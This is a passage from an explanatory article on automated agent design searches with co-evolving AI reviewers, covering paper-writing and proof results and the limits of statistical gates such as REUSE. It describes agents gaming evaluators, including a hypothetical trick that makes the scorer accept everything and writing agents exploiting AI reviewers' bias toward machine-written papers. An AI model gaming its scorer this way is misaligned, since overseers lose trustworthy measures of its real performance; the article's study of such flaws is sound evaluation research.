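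The largest gain was in writing scientific papers, a task without an objective test. On average, four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by an agent from this search, compared with 21.8% for an agent from a search that used a fixed evaluator and a similar number of tokens. One of the reviewers came from the new system itself, but the lead remains without it (42.0% compared with 25.7%). The reviewers hardly agree, however. One accepted 2% of the new agent's papers and another 81%, so it is hard to say how good the papers are.

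On mathematical proofs, where the grader is harder to fool, the best new agent scored 4.33 out of 7, slightly more than the 4.07 of a system designed by people. But 55.0% of the hand-designed system's proofs were fully correct, compared with 48.3% of the new agent's. Iacob and colleagues describe all these results as early and based on short runs.

The system can also overfit to the fixed examples that anchor the judges. It tests one challenger judge after another on them, so a judge can win by luck or by fitting those particular examples. The lower confidence bound reduces the first risk but does not account for adaptive reuse. A REUSE-style gate might be more practical for judges than for agents, because judging a finished paper takes much less compute than a long agent run, which would allow a correspondingly larger set of examples.

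### Chance or a faulty scorer?

The reusable holdout, the Ladder, REUSE, PACE, SGM and TRUST all assume that the scorer grades each task correctly. They check whether a higher score on these tasks would carry over to others. A design that exploits the scorer would score higher on other tasks too. REUSE's theorem is about the expected score under the given scorer, so REUSE would correctly certify such a design as an improvement in that score.

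A strict gate can even favour exploits, because requiring stronger evidence blocks more of the modest real improvements, while a trick that works on every task still passes easily. Suppose the current agent solves 10 of 50 tasks, and a new one uses a trick that makes the scorer accept everything. The new agent wins on all 40 tasks where their results differ, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹². REUSE would promote it even in round 80, after three earlier promotions. A genuine improvement with 16 wins and 4 losses would have failed in round 2.

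Fresh tasks and sealed audits have the same scoring flaws as the search if they use the same scorer. SGM's rule that the agent must not be able to edit the evaluator prevents tampering but doesn't fix the evaluator's existing flaws.

Changing the evaluator is the only method described here that can remove a flaw in the scorer. In work by Iacob and colleagues, AI reviewers accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones, a bias that a writing agent could exploit. At a checkpoint, the system collected the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The new reviewers also had to stay accurate on the fixed examples, so they could not succeed by rejecting everything. The search found a reviewer that held both kinds of paper to a similar standard.

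This worked because the researchers already knew about the bias and could write an objective against it. The fixed examples alone had not revealed it. A flaw that nobody has noticed, and that the known answers don't penalise, would persist through every change of judge.
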